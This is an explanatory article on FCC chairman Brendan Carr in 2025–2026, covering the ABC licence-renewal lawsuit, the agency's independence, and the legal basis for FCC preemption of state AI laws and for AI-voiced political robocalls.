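In March 2026, during the administration's war with Iran, Carr warned broadcasters running "hoaxes and news distortions" to "correct course before their license renewals come up". He attached a post in which Trump complained about a headline in the Wall Street Journal, but the FCC does not regulate newspapers. The news distortion policy also requires deliberate falsification, and a disputed headline falls well short of that. The FCC almost never takes a licence away, and Scola found that the last cases were decades old.

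The following month, however, the FCC did move against licences held by Disney, ABC's parent company. In a skit before the White House Correspondents' Dinner, Kimmel joked that Melania Trump had a "glow like an expectant widow". He said afterwards that he was referring to the couple's age difference. Prosecutors then charged an armed man with attempting to assassinate the president at the dinner, and Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel. The next day the FCC ordered all eight stations ABC owns to apply for licence renewal within about a month. Their licences had two to five years left, according to CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*.

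Carr said the order had nothing to do with Kimmel. The FCC had been investigating Disney's DEI practices since March 2025, and he accused the company of stalling over documents. The stations filed "under protest" on 28 May. The National Association of Broadcasters, which often agrees with Carr on deregulation, called the order "unprecedented". Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026) reported that no major broadcaster had faced such an order in 50 years. The day after the filing, the FCC sent all broadcasters a reminder of their public-interest obligations.

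Disney had paid $16 million in 2024 to settle a Trump lawsuit that many lawyers thought it could win, but this time, under a new chief executive, it sued. ABC argued in an October filing that the FCC had passed over less intrusive ways of getting what it wanted (Katz, 2026, *ABC Says FCC Used License Renewals to Retaliate Against Disney*).

On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington, a Biden appointee, granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the review. To show unlawful retaliation, ABC had to establish that its speech was protected, that the FCC's action would deter an ordinary broadcaster from speaking, and that the speech had caused the action. AliKhan found that ABC was likely to succeed and wrote that it was "not a close case". Three parts of her reasoning matter most:

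- On deterrence, she held that the review itself was enough, because a broadcaster that loses its licences loses its business. The FCC had argued that the court should wait until it actually refused a renewal.
- On causation, she counted eleven calls by Trump in two years for the FCC to take ABC's licences. She found it "no coincidence" that the order came the day after his post about the skit, and wrote that Carr "has taken President Trump's rhetoric as his marching orders".
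- On the DEI explanation, she found that Disney had answered every query in that investigation, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026).

The last finding is the most damaging to Carr's account, because stalling was his stated reason for the early review. But AliKhan refused ABC's request to bar the FCC from "any actions, formal or informal," to coerce the network, because ABC had not specified what future threats it feared, Kunzelman and Bedayn reported in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*. The injunction therefore stops the licence proceeding but leaves Carr free to give more interviews like the one in September 2025. An FCC spokesperson called the ruling "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law", and Carr said the agency would appeal, Butts (2026) reported in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court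 Loss*.

### Carr's defence

Carr generally answers his critics by arguing that broadcasters differ from other media. In his view, they use public airwaves under licences that exclude everyone else from their frequencies, and in return they owe the public a service. He says his predecessors neglected that duty and he is enforcing it. The law gives him some support. Congress wrote the public-interest standard, and in 1969 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made stations present both sides of controversial issues, reasoning that frequencies were scarce.

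But the FCC itself dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987, and a duty to serve the public does not give officials a right to punish particular jokes. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously, in *NRA v. Vullo*, that regulators may not threaten companies to suppress speech they dislike. The First Amendment objection is strongest where Carr has acted against a programme just after Trump complained about it.

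Carr used to make this objection himself. Besides his 2019 remark about a "roving mandate", he praised political satire as a check on the powerful. In 2021, when House Democrats wrote to cable companies about misinformation on the channels they carried, he called it a "chilling transgression", although those Democrats had no power to withhold licences. As a remedy, Gomez called in November 2026 for the public-interest standard to be defined, according to *Carr Defends Severs as Gomez Seeks Hard Limits on FCC* (Coats, 2026). A clear definition would also limit Democratic chairs.

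### Independence and the commission in late 2026

The Senate Commerce Committee questioned Carr at a hearing on 17 December 2025. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked whether the FCC was an independent agency, as its website described it. Carr replied that, formally speaking, it was not. The FCC removed the word "independent" from that description before the hearing ended.

Carr argued that the Communications Act does not protect commissioners from dismissal by the president. The text contains no such protection, but both parties had treated the agency as independent for decades, and Carr himself had called it independent in his *Mandate* chapter. If the FCC answers to the president, it is also harder for Carr to maintain that an order issued the day after a presidential demand did not result from that demand.

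In November 2026 the commission still had only three members, Carr, Trusty and Gomez. In August Trump had nominated Danielle Thumann Severs, Carr's former senior counsel, to an empty seat. Luján accused her of giving false testimony at her confirmation hearing. The agency denied this, and Carr said she had been honest. Luján also predicted that Carr would be gone within "another three or four months" (Butts, 2026, *Senator Questions Carr’s Future at FCC*).

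Carr was still making plans for 2027. He had scheduled a December vote on a proposal to let the FCC approve deals that exceed its limits on local station ownership (McLane, 2026, *FCC Will Vote on Ownership Rules in December*). On 2 December he told a conference of telecommunications lawyers that this would complete "Step 1" for broadcasting. The next question was what to do with television stations' spectrum, and the options included a newer transmission standard, ATSC 3.0, and an auction. Carr said he had not settled on an option but wanted to preserve local stations (Tayloe and Daneman, 2026, *Carr: FCC Isn't 'All In' on ATSC 3.0*).

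## How AI entered his agenda, 2024 to 2026

### Two votes in 2024

Carr cast his first notable votes on AI in 2024, while in the Republican minority. That January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and suggested they skip the state's primary and "save" their votes for November. Within weeks, all five commissioners, including Carr, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the 1991 law on robocalls.

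The 1991 law already prohibited most calls to mobile phones that used an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent. A caller with voice-cloning software might have argued that the ban did not apply, because the software produced the speech during the call and a copy of a real person's voice was not artificial. The FCC ruled that the ban covered cloned voices. Congress had told the agency to write rules under this law, so the vote fit easily with Carr's view that the FCC should keep to the powers Congress gives it.

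The FCC fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million for falsifying caller ID, not for using a cloned voice. Swenson (2026) notes in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the consultant said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and that he was acquitted of criminal voter suppression charges.

Carr dissented in July 2024 when the FCC's Democratic majority proposed, in a 3–2 vote, that broadcasters, cable companies and satellite services ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated content. If the answer was yes, the station would have to say so on air and in its public file on political advertising. The proposal would not have banned any ad.

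Carr argued that the FCC should not change the rules for political speech shortly before a national election, and that it had no legal authority to do so. He also thought the labels would confuse voters, because the same ad would carry a government-mandated disclaimer on broadcast television but not on streaming services or social networks, which the FCC does not regulate. Viewers might conclude that the unlabelled version was free of AI.

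The point about confusion is good, but it applies to much of what the FCC does. The equal-time rule, which Carr has since enforced more strictly, also covers broadcasters but not YouTube. On authority, Rosenworcel replied, reasonably, that stations already had to identify who paid for political ads and keep records of them. The FCC never adopted the proposal.

### From the AI Action Plan to the executive order

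By 2025 the main dispute over AI in Washington was about state regulation. Colorado had passed a broad law on discrimination by automated systems in 2024, and other states were considering their own. Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate rejected it 99–1 in July 2025. The administration then looked for ways to limit state laws without new legislation.

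The White House published its AI Action Plan later that month. The plan directed the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's work under the Communications Act. In September Carr suggested how they might, saying the FCC could step in where state or local rules effectively blocked modern infrastructure, which is the language of Section 253 of the act.

On 30 September the FCC adopted a notice of inquiry on state and local obstacles to building wired networks. Most of it covered familiar matters such as permits and fees, but the agency also asked for comment on whether state or local AI rules were holding back telecommunications service. Carr was using the notice, which had no binding force, to collect evidence for a claim of authority that the FCC had not yet made.

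President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register (2025), gives several agencies work to do:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws, and to issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
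- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, had 90 days to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs".
- The FCC's chairman must start a proceeding on a possible national standard for what AI developers report and disclose, which would override state laws that conflict with it.

Unlike the order's other deadlines, the FCC's 90 days under section 6 begin when Commerce publishes its identification of state laws, not when Trump signed the order. Some reports gave 11 March 2026 as the FCC's deadline, but that was Commerce's. If Commerce had published on that date, Carr would have had until 9 June. If Commerce never publishes, the order never requires him to act, though nothing in section 6 stops him from starting before Commerce publishes.

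Section 6 requires Carr only to "initiate a proceeding to determine whether to adopt" a standard, which is less than many headlines implied. Another notice of inquiry would probably be enough, and the FCC could end the proceeding by deciding against a standard. Agencies must also carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". A president cannot give the FCC authority that Congress withheld, and section 6 does not name any statute that gives the FCC authority to adopt a standard.

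The proposed standard would cover only reporting and disclosure, so it would have little effect on Colorado's original rules on discrimination, but it could conflict directly with laws such as California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed the day before the FCC adopted its notice of inquiry. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. If a weak federal standard displaced these laws, the public would know less about such risks.

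Section 6 also fits awkwardly with section 4, which requires Commerce to identify state laws that may compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A mandatory federal standard would compel disclosure too, so a company that persuaded a court to strike down a state's reporting rule as compelled speech could use much the same argument against the FCC.

When the subject came up at the Senate hearing on 17 December, six days after the order, Carr said he was "open-minded" and did not commit to a particular standard or legal theory. But at the same hearing he denied that the FCC was formally independent of the president, and on that view section 6 is an instruction he has to follow.

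### The missing Commerce list

The Commerce Department missed its deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the department had neither completed nor announced its evaluation, and that the FTC's statement and the notice on broadband funds were also late. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. The FCC did not respond to questions.

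Two months later, in June, Andy Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) that Commerce had still not published, and that the delay had left the FCC "in limbo". On 29 November Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reviewed a year of attempts to override state AI laws. It listed the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed FTC statement, but no FCC proceeding. The omission is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that Carr had not opened one.

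The other parts of the campaign moved faster. The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's law, and the department joined the case two weeks later. The state agreed to pause enforcement, and in May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement before any court ruled on the legal arguments. The FTC finally sought comment on its policy statement on 1 July. It argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

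In March the White House had also asked Congress for a statute, which would avoid most of these doubts. Jung, whose organisation generally favours light regulation, argued that only Congress had the authority for broad preemption. By November the leading bill was the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

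Those areas overlap heavily with what the FCC is to consider under section 6, so the bill could make an FCC standard unnecessary or undercut it. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reported. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. If Congress adopted that approach, Carr would find it very hard to argue that federal policy requires overriding stricter state laws.

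### Does Section 253 reach AI?

Carr's legal argument depends on Section 253, which shields only a "telecommunications service" from state and local rules. Harold Feld, a senior vice president at the consumer group Public Knowledge, says AI is not a telecommunications service, as do 23 attorneys general who opposed preemption in a filing with the FCC.

The Communications Act defines telecommunications as the transmission of information of the user's choosing, between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A phone call fits this definition because the network delivers what the caller said. A chatbot composes a reply that the user did not write, so a law about how a company trains or tests such a model does not regulate telecommunications.

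But Carr can make a narrower argument that does not depend on calling AI a telecommunications service. Phone companies use AI to manage traffic, predict equipment failures and block scam calls. If a state's AI law made those uses so expensive that a company could not build or run its network properly, the law could have the effect of prohibiting telephone service. The FCC's 2018 order on small cells, which read Section 253 broadly, would help him.

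This argument is sound, but it covers few of the laws the administration dislikes. The FCC would have to show that a particular law was holding back a particular kind of telecommunications service. It is hard to see how SB 53 does that, since requiring an AI developer to publish a safety plan does not stop Verizon from connecting calls. A state limit on data centres would be closer to Carr's idea of modern infrastructure, but a data centre mostly stores and processes information. Section 253 might therefore protect a telecommunications line running to a data centre but not the data centre itself.

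The states have a further defence in Section 253, which preserves their power to protect public safety and consumers' rights if their rules are competitively neutral and meet the section's other conditions. After *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to defer to the FCC's reading of any of these phrases.

Even a complete victory would not give Carr what section 6 describes. Section 253 lets the FCC preempt a state requirement that violates it, after notice and comment and only to the extent necessary to correct the violation. It does not authorise the FCC to write national disclosure rules for AI companies, most of which the agency has never regulated.

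### How Title I weakens the case

The classification of broadband further weakens Carr's position. He has always wanted it classified under Title I, as an information service, and the Sixth Circuit has now held that it belongs there. But Section 253 protects telecommunications services, so if broadband is not one, the section does not cover a state rule that hinders only broadband.

Carr can partly get around this because the FCC reasoned in 2018 that Section 253 still applies where the same equipment carries both broadband and a telecommunications service, as most mobile networks do. That reasoning helps a carrier that wants to put an antenna on a lamp post, but it helps much less with an AI company whose product reaches customers over somebody else's broadband connection.

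Carr could instead argue that AI is an information service. The definition covers a capability for "generating" or "transforming" information via telecommunications, which fits an online chatbot fairly well. Under this theory, state AI laws frustrate federal policy because Congress wanted information services to develop without heavy regulation.

The FCC tried a version of that theory after the 2017 repeal of net neutrality, and lost. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the agency defended its blanket ban on state net neutrality rules mainly by arguing that internet traffic crosses state lines too freely for anyone to regulate the in-state part separately, and that states must respect a policy in federal law of leaving information services alone.

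The D.C. Circuit held that neither the difficulty of separating in-state from interstate traffic nor a general statement of policy by Congress gives an agency regulatory power, though that difficulty can matter when the agency already has authority over the service. The court wrote that where the agency lacks power to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

This is a serious problem for a chairman who wants light regulation, because an agency can sometimes choose not to regulate a service and stop states from regulating it, but only if it has authority over that service. In the 2017 repeal, Carr and his colleagues also decided that Section 706, a provision on encouraging broadband deployment, gave the FCC no independent regulatory power. Some earlier commissions had relied on Section 706, but Carr would have to abandon his 2017 reading to use it now.

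In *Mozilla*, the court allowed that a specific state rule might still conflict with a valid federal one. If Carr could find a state AI law that made it impossible for a phone company to follow an FCC rule on, say, emergency calls, he would have a respectable case. But he would have to identify the rule and show the conflict separately for each state law, which would fall far short of the single national standard the president wants.

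Moving broadband back to Title II would strengthen the FCC's position against state broadband rules, but the Sixth Circuit has ruled out that change and Carr does not want it. The change also would not make AI models telecommunications services.

### Light regulation and political robocalls

In March 2026 Carr called for government to regulate AI lightly and with humility about what regulators know. He has taken a similar position on broadband since 2017, and both positions have merit because early rules can lock in a mistaken guess about a young technology. But humility is also a reason to seek information. Through disclosure rules like California's, officials can learn what developers are finding without the state deciding how anyone should build a model.

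The administration's tone hardened that autumn. On 19 September Trump wrote that AI's opponents hoped for its "decimation or destruction" and that he would not let this happen. The headline of Hearn (2026), *Trump, Carr Tell AI Policy Alarmists and Doomsayers*, paired Carr with the president and likened the alarm to a second "net neutrality hoax". The comparison fits Carr's account of the 2017 repeal but is a poor guide to catastrophic AI risk. Slower downloads would have been visible and could have been reversed, while an AI-assisted attack that killed many people could not be. The headline also does not show what Carr himself thinks about that kind of risk.

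A dispute over robocalls brought Carr back to the first AI question he had voted on. On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative group that spends heavily on elections, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices, including AI-generated ones, in calls to mobile phones without prior consent. Four days later the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited comments and set a final deadline of 19 October, about two weeks before the midterm elections.

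Club for Growth asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices without the consent of the people they call, while keeping the 2024 ruling that such voices are "artificial". Callers could make up to three calls to each person in 30 days and would have to let people opt out. The group argued that the change would protect political speech, improve polling and help campaigns reach voters in more languages. It also pointed out that political callers may already make such calls to landlines without consent.

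The landline comparison is reasonable, but people carry mobile phones everywhere, and AI has changed what an automated call can do. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, warned that a system holding a live conversation could make false promises about a candidate or manipulate the voter. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worried about deception in the last days of a campaign, when there is little time to correct it. Commissioner Gomez predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", Swenson reported. Other laws against voter intimidation and some kinds of deception would still apply, but the consent rule can make a call unlawful even if no one proves that its message was false.

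The FCC did not answer Swenson's questions about the petition. It had sought comment quickly enough that it could decide before the election, though agencies often seek comment on requests they later refuse. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the request as pending on 20 October. On 30 October, four days before the election, EPIC was still urging the FCC to reject the petition and mentioned no decision.
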